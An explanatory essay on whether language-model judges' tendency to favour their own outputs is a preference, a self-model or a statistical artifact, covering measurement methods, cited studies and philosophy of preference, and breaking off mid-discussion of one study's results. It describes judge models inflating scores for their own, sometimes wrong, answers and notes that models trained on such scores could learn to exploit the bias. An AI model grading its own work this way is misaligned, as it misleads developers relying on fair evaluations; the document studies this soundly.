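# Whether language-model self-favouritism is a preference, a self-model or a statistical artifact

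## What does it mean to say that a model judge favours itself?

A judge model is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) used to grade text, either by scoring a single answer or by choosing the better of two. Judge models often grade their own output above text from other models or from people. Researchers call this tendency self-preference bias, a name that suggests it happens because the model prefers itself. Self-favouritism is a more neutral term for any extra score or votes that a judge model gives its own output, whatever the cause. Researchers have measured self-favouritism many times and still disagree about how to interpret it.

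### Why developers let models grade models

Many requests to a chatbot, such as one for a travel post about Hawaii, have no single correct answer. Older automatic metrics, which compare an answer with a reference text, work badly on them, and human grading is slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried language models as a substitute for human graders. They collected answers from six models to 80 two-part questions, had both language models and 58 people (mostly graduate students) compare the answers, and checked how often the verdicts matched. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human graders 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time.

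Language models now act as judges in benchmarks, reward modelling (where the judge's scores become the training signal for another model), self-refinement (where a model criticises and rewrites its own draft) and the oversight of AI systems (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*). In several of these uses, one model both writes and grades. For example, *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from scientists' requests to AI agents, has a panel of three judges, and two of them, gpt-5.6-sol and grok-4.5, are also contestants. If a judge gave its own work extra points, it would distort the rankings. The same bias could do more harm in training, because a model that learns from the judge's scores would learn to earn the extra points too.

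### Two formats

In the pairwise format, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks one. In a typical prompt, from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng's *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), the judge sees a news article and two anonymous summaries, and must say which summary it prefers by replying with only "1" or "2". Because the prompt itself supplies the word "prefer", we should be careful about reading a "1" as the report of a preference.

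In the individual format, the judge sees and scores one text at a time. Panickssery and colleagues used a scale of one to five. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a scale of one to seven, with separate scores for four qualities such as originality and coherence. Because the judge doesn't compare texts, researchers can detect any self-favouritism only by comparing the scores afterwards.

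Pairwise comparison requires many judgments for a long list of models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Individual scoring requires fewer, but as Zheng and colleagues point out, the scores can fail to reflect small differences between two answers, and they tend to shift when the judge model changes.

### From a verdict to a number

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software then selects one. A researcher with access to these probabilities can see which text the judge favoured and how strongly. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1", 0.20 to "2", and the remaining 0.20 to tokens that don't answer the question. The normalised probability of a vote for the first text is the probability of "1" divided by the total for the two valid answers, which is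 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

The position of a text also affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues show a case in which GPT-4 called an answer from GPT-3.5 the more detailed one when it came first, then switched to the rival answer when the two changed places. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order, and take the average. If $p_1$ is the normalised probability of a vote for the judge's own answer when that answer comes first, and $p_2$ the same when it comes second, then the score for one question is

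$$s = \frac{p_1 + p_2}{2}$$

A judge that always picks the first text scores (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, as it should, because its votes carry no information about the texts.

The aggregate self-preference score is the mean of $s$ over all the questions. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write it as

$$\mathrm{SP}(J, R, \mathcal{X}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\left[s_J(x, o_J, o_R)\right]$$

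where $J$ is the judge, $R$ the rival model, $\mathcal{X}$ the set of questions, and $o_J$ and $o_R$ the two models' answers to question $x$. In words, it is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Here is an invented example with four questions:

| Question | Own answer first | Own answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
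| 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The self-preference score is (0.80 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.65. The score would have been 0.81 if the researcher had always put the judge's own answer first, and 0.49 if it had always come second.

Some researchers count whole votes instead of averaging probabilities. Chen and colleagues let the judge declare a tie, present the answers in both orders, and record a tie whenever the two runs name different winners. Their self-preference ratio is the share of comparisons that the judge's own answer wins outright. On the invented numbers, the judge's own answer wins questions 1 and 4, and questions 2 and 3 are ties, so the ratio is 0.50 even though the rival wins no questions. Both measures are reasonable, but a self-preference ratio of 0.50 doesn't mean the same thing as an average probability of 0.50, and here it doesn't show that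 the judge is neutral.

Individual scores can also use the probabilities. The researcher averages all the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, instead of taking the one number the judge prints. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), which uses the same technique on another subject, gives the example of a judge that puts 60% on the token "30" and 40% on "40", for a score of 34. To compare such scores with pairwise results, Panickssery and colleagues divide the judge's score for its own text by the sum of its scores for both texts. A judge that gives its own text 4.2 and its rival's 3.8 then gets 4.2 / 8.0 = 0.525. This makes the two formats look more alike than they are. On a scale of one to five, the ratio always lies between 1/6 and 5/6, and for two decent texts it will nearly always be close to one half.

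### A surplus over what?

The 0.65 in the example does not show bias on its own, because a fair judge would report roughly that figure if its answers were better than the rival's on about two thirds of the questions. Measuring a surplus requires a baseline, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from people choosing different baselines.

Human opinion is one possible benchmark for quality. In experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 had self-preference scores of 0.705 and 0.912 on two sets of news articles. GPT-3.5 scored 0.582 and 0.431, so on the second set it chose the other summary more often than its own. Llama 2 scored near 0.5 on both, but it also reversed most of its verdicts when the summaries swapped places, which by itself pulls the average towards 0.5. Human annotators who compared the same models' summaries chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 57% of the time and over Llama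 2 63% of the time. Panickssery and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's self-favouritism is out of proportion to its lead in quality. The direction seems right, but the size of the gap is hard to judge from these figures because GPT-4's averages also include comparisons with human-written summaries, against which every judge favoured itself most.

Panickssery and colleagues also give an argument that needs no human ratings. Take two models, each judging its own summaries against the other's. If both judges saw the same differences in quality and the first gave its own summaries a score of 0.7, the second would give its own 0.3, and the two scores would add up to 1. They report that the scores added up to more than 1 for every pair of judges, so each judge rated its own text higher than the other judge did. This doesn't show why, because two judges that each reward the kind of wording they produce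 would give the same result even if neither had any notion of authorship.

A third baseline is the scores that other judge models give the same text. *K-Bench* takes the gap between the score a judge gives its own work and the average score it gives everyone else's, then subtracts the same gap calculated from the other judges' scores. If a judge gives its own work 7 and the rest 5 on average, while the other judges give that work 6.5 and the rest 5.5, the gaps are 2 and 1, which leaves an excess of 1. The subtraction removes the judge's general strictness and the quality of its work as rated by the other judges. On the real panel, this measure showed that the strictest judge was markedly less strict with itself.

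A judge can even appear to favour itself on one measure and disfavour itself on another. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models answer medical questions and then rank and score all the answers, including their own. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the rest of the panel did, and all eight showed the effect. But one judge, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, which alone would suggest the opposite of self-favouritism, while ranking them above 93.7% of competing answers. Both results are possible because a harsh grader can give its own answers low scores and everyone else's even lower ones.

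Peers are an imperfect standard too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that using several judges and reversing the order of presentation address differences between judges, but not any bias they share.

### Where the finding came from

The first reports of self-favouritism came from work on benchmarks. In June 2023 Zheng and colleagues listed it alongside the effect of position and a bias towards long answers. They called it "self-enhancement bias", a term from a 1986 paper by the psychologist Jonathon Brown on how people judge themselves and others. Compared with human graders, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the two judges that did also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues wrote that with so little data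 and such small differences they could not determine whether the bias existed. They added that a better test would be difficult because an answer cannot easily be rewritten in another model's style without changing its quality.

Others soon studied the same tendency under other names. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) called it egocentric bias and measured it with the competing models' names replaced by "System Star" and "System Square". *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (2023) found that automatic graders of summaries tended to give the model they were built on higher scores than human ratings supported. The study of cognitive biases found less self-favouritism in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, whereas Panickssery and colleagues, using a different task, found more.

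Panickssery and colleagues (2024) changed the question from whether judges favour themselves to why. They asked whether a model favours a text *because* the model itself wrote it, and tested this by training models to get better at telling their own text from that of others. They say that they follow "the prosaic rather than the intentional interpretation", and that they use "self" without claiming that a language model has any notion or representation of itself. In the prosaic sense, "its own text" means only that the same underlying model wrote the text and is grading it. The writing and the grading are separate runs with different prompts, and the grading prompt doesn't record that the model wrote the text. A model can therefore favour its own text without recognising it, just as a teacher marking anonymous scripts might favour an essay that she wrote years ago and has forgotten.

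Papers differ on what counts as a judge favouring itself. Roytburg and colleagues reserve the term for cases where the judge's own answer is the worse one, and ask how much more likely the judge is to vote for that answer than for a similarly bad answer from another model. Chen and colleagues mention a wider definition, which includes favouring anything that resembles the judge's own output. Under the wider definition, favouring a familiar style is a form of self-favouritism, but a researcher testing whether authorship matters has to treat familiar style as a confounder.

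The remaining surplus has three main readings, and each could be right about part of it, since every score is an average over many verdicts. On the artifact reading, the surplus is a by-product of good answers, judging errors and wording the judge finds statistically predictable, and authorship has no effect of its own. On the self-model reading, the judge has a representation of itself, and connecting a text with that representation changes the score. On the preference reading, the model values things partly because they are its own, and this also guides its choices outside grading.

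## What would make the favouritism a preference?

Suppose a judge model picks its own answers in two thirds of its comparisons, though they are no better than the rival's. One school of economists would say the judge prefers its own answers because it chooses them. Critics would first ask what the judge took the two options to be, and whether it would choose the same way outside the test. This argument is much older than language models, and it helps to settle when favouritism would count as a preference.

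### Is choosing enough?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it ranks one thing against another and belongs to some agent. This differs from the claim that one thing is simply better than another. A dog-show judge, for example, can think that the poodle meets the standard best and still want the spaniel to win. Researchers usually ask judge models which answer is better, so a model that picks its own answer may only be misjudging quality.

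Revealed preference theory closes this gap by defining preference through choice. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed it in 1938 to free economics from claims about mental states. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that the theory takes choice as basic and treats a preference ordering as only a formal summary of choices. In the simplest version, an agent finds X at least as good as Y if it ever chooses X from a set that also contains Y. It strictly prefers X if, in addition, it never chooses Y when X is available. Choices must also be consistent. If an agent chooses X when it could have had Y, it must not choose Y and reject X from another set that contains both.

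By this standard, a judge that always votes for its own answer, in both orders, prefers that answer, and no further evidence is needed. A judge that always votes for whichever text comes first will choose each text over the other when the order is swapped, so it would count as indifferent under the simplest version of the theory. Llama 2 comes close to this, since it reversed most of its verdicts when Panickssery and colleagues swapped the summaries.

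The economist Amartya Sen objected that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the agent is trying to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Erna, a dinner guest. Offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, she politely takes nothing. If the basket had also held an orange, she would have taken the apple. Her choices break the consistency rule but make sense as good manners. Sen also didn't think consistency was enough. *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) quotes him as saying that someone whose choices never conflict must be "a bit of a fool" if they have no use for the distinctions between the different things we call preference.

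The philosopher Daniel Hausman also rejects revealed preference, but he argues in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023) that economists need only one concept of preference, not several as Sen holds. He defines a preference as a total ranking that takes in everything that influences a choice except the agent's beliefs and the constraints on what it can do. Erna's manners would therefore be part of her preference.

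Hausman's main argument against defining preference as choice is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so we can't infer a person's preference from their choice without knowing what they believe.

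Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the theory can allow for beliefs when it describes the options. On this account, Tony chose from a list that didn't include Vesuvio, and preference can still be a pattern in choices. Hausman answers that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice, and that an observer can't tell from their behaviour what either of them chose. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, describes other defenders, who say the theory never denied that people have motives. Angner (2022), in *What Preferences Really Are*, argues that economics doesn't need an explicit definition of preference at all.

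Thoma's and Hausman's accounts are closer than they look when applied to judge models, because both depend on what the agent took its options to be. A vote for text A might be a choice of "my text over someone else's" or of "the clear text over the muddled one", and the vote would look the same. So even on Thoma's version of revealed preference, votes alone can't show that a judge prefers its own text because it is its own. Hausman's concept is also wide enough that a judge drawn to familiar wording might count as preferring that wording, which isn't the same as preferring itself.

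Some philosophers hold that preferences are states of mind, which machines lack. Hausman accepts Guala's argument that we can attribute preferences to robots if "preferences" means dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, though their causes will differ from those of human preferences. This weaker sense is enough for the tests below. In those tests, "belief" means whatever state of the model carries the information about who wrote a text.

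### Four conditions

Unlike a one-off response tendency, a preference guides choice across different situations. Four kinds of evidence, some stronger than others, bear on whether self-favouritism does this.

One sign of a preference is that it stays stable when the framing changes. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) notes that we often learn what people prefer by asking which thing they would choose, which they like better or which they think would be better. A judge model might answer these questions differently. If it prefers its own text, it should favour that text however the question is worded. When asked which of two drafts to delete, it should therefore name the other model's, whereas a judge with only a habit of naming its own text would name its own.

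A preference needn't be perfectly stable, even in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which people construct their preferences when asked, so the wording influences the result. Hausman says that a preference can rest on a whim and needn't last, and he treats independence from context as an idealisation. New wording can also change the options. Hausman discusses Thoma's example of someone who, without contradicting herself, drinks coffee one morning for the taste and tea the next to stay calm for a meeting. An unstable verdict counts against a preference mainly when the new wording changes nothing relevant to the choice.

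The judge's verdict should also depend on whether it takes the text to be its own, which the other conditions don't guarantee. A model that likes short sentences might choose them under every framing, say that it likes them, and give something up to get them. If it also writes short sentences, it will favour its own work, but only because it has a real preference for short sentences.

What the model says about its attitudes is weaker evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to treat people's answers about what they prefer: as one more piece of behaviour, or as reports from someone with privileged access to their own mind. We can't assume that a language model's answers are reports of the second kind. Hausman points out that we can infer that Amy believes something from her saying "I believe it" only if we assume that she aims to tell the truth. A model's statement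 that it values its own work adds some support for a preference if its verdicts agree, but a denial of bias is only weak evidence against one, since training might have taught the model to sound modest regardless of its verdicts.

Choices outside grading would be the strongest evidence. Hausman objects that if preferences are just choices, the answer to "Why did David choose x?" is always that he preferred x, which explains nothing. A preference becomes informative when it predicts something new. In his voting example, how people voted last time helps to predict their next vote only so far as it shows which policies and personalities they want. Similarly, a judge's preference for its own work should help to predict which model it would hand a task to, or whether it would keep its own draft when offered a better one.

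Some of these choices should require giving something up to get the preferred option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a dealer can keep charging her 10 cents a swap forever. The example is meant to show what is wrong with circular preferences, but the payment also shows how much a preference weighs against something else.

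A researcher could let a model earn points for solving tasks, then deduct points if it submits its own draft instead of an equally good one from another model. If the model accepts a two-point deduction but not a five-point one, that gives a rough measure of how strongly it prefers its own draft. This works only if points matter to the model, which the researcher would have to show from its other choices. A model that accepts no deduction might still prefer its own draft, but too weakly to give up even the smallest number of points tested.

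### The author and the anonymous page

An author judging a writing competition might praise an anonymous page without knowing that she wrote it. She would have praised the page just as much if a stranger had written it, so she isn't being vain. If she then learns that the page is hers and praises it more, the extra praise does depend on her knowing that she wrote it.

The philosophers John Perry and David Lewis both wrote about this distinction in 1979. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He then imagines seeing himself in a mirror without knowing it. He points at the man with the sack and says, truly, "he is making a mess". This belief is about Perry, but it makes him push his cart faster to catch the man. He stops and looks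 in his own cart only when he comes to believe "I am making a mess". Philosophers call the first belief *de re* (about a particular thing) and the second *de se* (about oneself as oneself). The author who praises the anonymous page is in the same position as Perry at the mirror.

Using a name doesn't solve the problem. Perry points out that the belief "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was John Perry. This affects how researchers should word their labels. When GPT-4 is the judge, "GPT-4 wrote this" and "you wrote this" refer to the same author, but the first identifies the text as the judge's own only if the judge connects that name with itself.

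*Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (Lewis, 1979) treats believing something about oneself as ascribing a property to oneself. Lewis imagines two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest, but neither knows which of the two he is, so what they lack must be knowledge of another kind. Lewis extends the point to desire. Wanting to be the god on the tallest mountain differs from wanting there to be such a god. For a judge model, wanting GPT-4's answer to win would likewise differ from wanting "my" answer to win, even if the judge is GPT-4.

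One can also mistake someone else for oneself. Lewis discusses Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. According to Lewis, Heimson and Hume ascribe the same property to themselves, but only Hume is right. Because beliefs help cause behaviour, Lewis wants to describe the two men's state of mind in the same way. By the same reasoning, a judge that mistakes another model's text for its own should treat that text as it would its own.

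The word "own" needs some care when a model is the judge, because one run of the model writes the text and another grades it. Lewis has a similar problem with an insomniac who wonders what time it is. He solves it by treating the man at each moment, rather than the man over his whole life, as the one who wonders. If we treat a grading run the same way, favouring a text as its own has to mean favouring it as the work of the model the run belongs to.

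Philosophers dispute how important "I" thoughts are for action. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (2021), a revised version of a 1990 essay, denies that acting generally requires us to take account of the relations that words such as "I" mark. Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, maintains that some indexicals are essential, at least in the sense he originally meant. If the critic is right, a system might serve its own interests without any "I" thought, but the author at the competition would still not be favouring the page as hers.

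### A two-by-two experiment

The author and Heimson suggest an experiment. She has her own text and doesn't take it to be hers, while a judge in Heimson's position has someone else's text and takes it to be its own. Adding the two cases in which the judge is right about the author gives four combinations. A researcher collects texts by the judge and by another model, then has the judge score every text twice, once with a label that names the judge as the author and once with a label that names the other model. Chae and colleagues have tried such labels on real judges, but the scores here are invented, on a scale of one to ten:

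| Actual author | Stated author: self | Stated author: other |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 7.8 | 6.8 |
| Other | 6.6 | 6.2 |

Let $Y_{as}$ be the average score for actual author $a$ and stated author $s$, with $S$ for self and $O$ for other. The own-text effect is the difference that the actual author makes while real authorship stays hidden. It stays hidden here because every text gets both labels, so the label says nothing about who really wrote it. Averaged over the two labels, the effect is

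$$\frac{(Y_{SS}-Y_{OS})+(Y_{SO}-Y_{OO})}{2}=\frac{1.2+0.6}{2}=0.9$$

The own-label effect is the difference that the label makes when the text stays the same:

$$\frac{(Y_{SS}-Y_{SO})+(Y_{OS}-Y_{OO})}{2}=\frac{1.0+0.4}{2}=0.7$$

The interaction is how much more the label matters for the judge's own texts than for the other model's:

$$(Y_{SS}-Y_{SO})-(Y_{OS}-Y_{OO})=1.0-0.4=0.6$$

If the researcher had used only true labels, the judge would have given its own texts 7.8 and the others 6.2, a surplus of 1.6. The own-text and own-label effects always add up to this surplus, here 0.9 + 0.7, but true labels alone can't show how much each contributes. The interaction might mean that the judge doubts a false claim to authorship when the wording looks unfamiliar. It might also come from the scale, for instance if the judge rarely uses part of it.

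The next table shows simplified patterns, again with invented scores. Each cell under "scores" lists, in order, the scores for the judge's text labelled correctly, the judge's text labelled as the other model's, the other model's text labelled as the judge's, and the other model's text labelled correctly.

| What drives the scores | Scores | Own-text effect | Own-label effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
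| Artifact: quality, error or familiar wording | 7, 7, 6, 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-model, favourable, believes every label | 7, 6, 7, 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Self-model, critical, believes every label | 5, 6, 5, 6 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Self-model, favourable, believes an own-label only if the wording fits | 7, 6, 6, 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Preference for itself, believes every label | 7, 6, 7, 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A judge that recognises its own texts perfectly, ignores the labels and scores its own texts higher would also produce 7, 7, 6, 6, so an own-text effect can't by itself rule out a self-model or a preference. A favourable self-model and a preference also give identical scores, so no amount of data from this experiment could separate them. In the worked example, where both effects are present, quality or familiar wording could account for much of the 0.9 while something else produces the 0.7.

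### What an own-label effect leaves open

If a judge favours texts because it takes them to be its own, then changing its belief about who wrote a text should change its verdict on the same text. A preference about oneself therefore requires an own-label effect, but only if the label changes the judge's belief. A judge that ignores the label, or recognises the text anyway, could show no effect and still have the preference, so a researcher has to check whether the judge believed the label.

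A judge that gives higher scores to text labelled as its own may be using the label as evidence of quality, so this effect alone does not establish a preference. Similarly, a wine taster may score a glass higher once she learns that it comes from a vineyard with a good record, even if she doesn't care about the vineyard. One check is to label the same text as the work of another model that the judge rates just as highly. If the score rises by the same amount, expected quality is the simpler explanation.

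The words "you wrote this" might also raise the score without a self-model. People often defend their own work in writing, and a language model could have learned to follow such words with praise. If the effect depends on the phrase, it should weaken when the researcher conveys the same information in other words or asks for a different kind of choice. Labels alone can't rule out this explanation, so the conditions about framing, stated attitudes and other choices are needed too.

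A model can also have a self-model and no preference about itself. Suppose a judge represents itself as bad at dates, so it checks dates more strictly in texts it takes to be its own and gives those texts lower scores. Its self-model has changed the result, even though the judge has no wish to win or lose. Lewis's gods don't know which of the two they are. One of them could learn that he lives on the tallest mountain and be just as happy to live on the other mountain. A model could likewise know which texts are its own and use that knowledge only to decline to grade them.

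## How much of it is answer quality or judging error?

A judge model can pick its own text for reasons unrelated to who wrote it. The text may be better, in which case the vote is correct. Or the judge may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones on that question, so it votes for some bad answers, both its own and other models'. Both explanations belong to the artifact reading, and researchers have tried to measure how much of the surplus they account for.

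### Questions with an answer key

The simplest way to control for quality is to ask questions that have a right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues used 500 maths problems (MATH500), 1,000 multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (sampled from the MMLU test) and a set of programming tasks (MBPP+), where running the code shows whether it works. Their 11 judges came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had between 3 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven rivals, which ranged from the small Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o. Earlier studies had often given each judge different rivals, so a judge that seemed to favour itself more might only have faced weaker competition.

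Models that answered more questions correctly also chose their own answers more often. Across the 11 judges, the correlation between accuracy and the self-preference ratio was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.82 on MMLU and 0.77 on MBPP+, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The more accurate models were also better judges, so a strong model that often chooses its own answer is often right to do so. On questions where exactly one of the two answers was right, the correlation between accuracy at answering and at judging was 0.80, 0.71 and 0.90 on the same three sets.

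Chen, Wei and colleagues calculated how often a judge's own answer was right when the judge voted for it, using only questions where one answer was right and the other wrong. For Qwen2.5-72B, the share was 97.3% on MATH500, 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on MBPP+.

These figures are weaker evidence of good judging than they seem, because a strong model can score highly on this measure even if it judges badly. Suppose a model is right in 95 of the 100 cases where it and a rival differ. If it always votes for itself without reading either answer, 95% of those votes will still be correct. The test is harder when the rival is of similar strength. Against GPT-4o on MMLU, only 45.0% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for itself went to a correct answer.

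Another of their measures avoids this problem by counting only the questions that the judge got wrong and the rival got right. Qwen2.5-72B still voted for its own answer 86.2% of the time on MATH500 and 73.5% on MMLU. The much weaker Llama-3.2-3B did so 32.7% and 30.1% of the time. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but they seem more likely to prefer their own answer when it is wrong. Chen, Wei and colleagues see this as overconfidence and call it harmful self-preference.

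Answer quality can't explain these votes, since the judge's own answer was wrong and the other was right, but judging error still could. The few questions that a strong model gets wrong probably include many with a plausible wrong answer. A model that gives that answer when writing may also accept it when grading, regardless of who wrote it.

### When there is no answer key

For open-ended requests, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team, used the majority verdict of three other models, called gold judges, as the standard of quality. The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which come from different families from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models in the main tests. The study used 500 questions each from AlpacaEval (everyday instructions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular falsehoods) and a German-to-English translation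 set.

Their measure, the DBG score, is the judge's win rate for its own answers minus the gold judges' win rate for the same answers. Let $\delta$ be how much better the judge's answer is than the rival's, and $b$ the judge's bias towards its own answer. If $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function that turns such a gap into a probability, then the score is

$$\mathrm{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

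This is the average probability of a vote for itself with the bias, minus what the probability would be without it.

Comparison with gold judges can change which models appear to favour themselves. When Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct judged each other's answers on AlpacaEval, Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins and Llama gave itself 50.0%. These add up to more than 100%, so by the argument of Panickssery and colleagues, each judge rated its own answers higher than the other judge did. But the gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so by their standard Qwen gave itself 2.2 points too little and Llama gave itself 4.5 points too much.

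Gold judges can be wrong too. Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare the answers of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 100 instructions. The annotators gave the larger model 63% of the wins, and the gold judges gave it 66%. The annotators and gold judges agreed on the winner in 74% of cases, but with those win rates they would agree in about 54% by chance. So the gold judges' verdicts seem fairly reliable for estimating how often a model wins, but less so for judging any single answer.

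On this measure, larger models appear less biased. Llama-3.1-8B had a DBG score of 21.6 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-70B had 0.4. Among Qwen models paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, scored 41.7 and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 2.1. This seems to conflict with the finding that stronger models favour their own wrong answers more often.

The formula may be part of the explanation. Suppose a strong and a weak model judge each other with the same bias, $b = 1$, and the quality gap is 3 in favour of the strong one. The bias raises the strong model's probability of voting for itself from 0.95 to 0.98, and the weak model's from 0.05 to 0.12. The weak model gets more than twice the score for the same bias, because the strong model would already vote for itself almost every time without it. However, this effect is too small to account for a score of 41.7.

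Closed models raise another difficulty, because their developers often don't release probabilities. Claude-3.5-Haiku changed more than 45% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places, and Chen, Wang and colleagues counted these as ties. In the remaining verdicts, it chose its own answer 96.6% of the time, while the gold judges chose Claude's answer 88.0% of the time. But the questions with stable verdicts are probably those where the answers differed most clearly in quality, and a fair judge might also choose Claude's answer more than 88% of the time on those questions.

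Other researchers control for quality by comparing judges with one another. *MLLM‑as‑a‑Judge Exhibits Self‑Preference Bias*, which studies judges that handle images as well as text, first standardises the scores each judge gives, to adjust for strictness, and then the scores each model's answers receive, to adjust for quality. It counts any remaining tendency of a model to score its own answers higher as self-favouritism. By this measure most of the judges favoured themselves, though GPT-4o did so relatively little. According to Roytburg and colleagues, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) also use third-party judges to control for quality, but their statistical model doesn't separate a judge's deserved votes for itself from undeserved ones. None of these methods shows whether a judge would have overrated another model's bad answer just as much.

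### What a coin-tossing judge looks like

Roytburg and colleagues start from the same idea as the DBG score. They define bias as the judge's average probability of voting for itself minus the share of questions on which its answer really is better. An answer key or a panel of gold judges decides which answer is better. They then split the bias into two parts:

$$\text{Bias} = \underbrace{(1-\text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP}}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{\text{Acc}\cdot(1-\text{LSP})}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

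Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is better than the rival's. Illegitimate self-preference (ILSP) is the average probability that the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and legitimate self-preference (LSP) is the same average when its answer is better.

Suppose a judge has the better answer on 60 of 100 questions. It picks its own answer with an average probability of 0.8 on those questions and 0.5 on the other 40. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The bias is the difference, 0.08, which is smaller than either error because the two partly cancel.

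Suppose a judge tosses a coin for every verdict. If its answers are better than the rival's on only 8% of questions, its unearned credit is 0.46 and its unrecognised merit is 0.04, so it appears to have a bias of +0.42. If its answers are better on 92% of questions, its apparent bias is −0.42. Random judging therefore makes a weak model appear to favour itself and a strong model appear to favour its rival, even though authorship has no effect on the verdicts.

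### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg and colleagues therefore study only the judge's votes for its own worse answers, which the quality of those answers can't explain. These votes still include judging errors. They compare the judge to a student who couldn't solve a problem and then has to choose between two worked solutions. The student may guess, or choose the one that looks neater, and will sometimes be wrong.

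To measure that error, they replace the judge's losing answer with a losing answer from another model, the proxy response. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B. The judge answered C, the rival answered B, and a third model also got the question wrong. The judge first compares its own answer with the rival's and votes for its own with a probability of 0.9, averaged over both orders. It then compares the third model's answer with the same answer by the rival, and votes for the third model's with a probability of 0.7. The judge is badly wrong both times, but only the difference of 0.2 could be self-favouritism. In symbols,

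$$d(x) = p_{\text{own}}(x) - p_{\text{proxy}}(x)$$

where $p_{\text{own}}(x)$ is the probability of a vote for the judge's own answer to question $x$, and $p_{\text{proxy}}(x)$ is the probability of a vote for the proxy response, each against the same answer by the rival. If several models failed the question, the researchers average the votes for their answers. Because the question and the rival's answer stay the same, the difficulty of the question affects both votes and should largely cancel out.

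A paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. For example, if four questions have differences of 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 0.1, the average is 0.1 and the standard error, which measures how much that average would vary from sample to sample, is about 0.04. The average is 2.4 times the standard error. With four questions, a ratio above 2.35 would occur less than 5% of the time if the judge treated its own wrong answers no better than other models'. The test is one-sided, so a judge that is reliably harsher on itself would not get a statistically significant result.

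The prompts don't tell the judge who wrote each answer, so the test measures how judgments differ when the text is the judge's own, and only for answers that lost. It doesn't show whether a judge also overrates its own good answers compared with equally good ones from other models.

### What survives the control

Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and colleagues and of both Chen teams. On MMLU, when the rival was right, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62.0%. That was 19.3 points higher than for the proxy responses, so it must have voted for other models' wrong answers with an average probability of about 43%. On questions it had failed, it was therefore only slightly better than chance at picking the right answer even when neither answer was its own, and it did noticeably worse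 when the wrong answer was its own.

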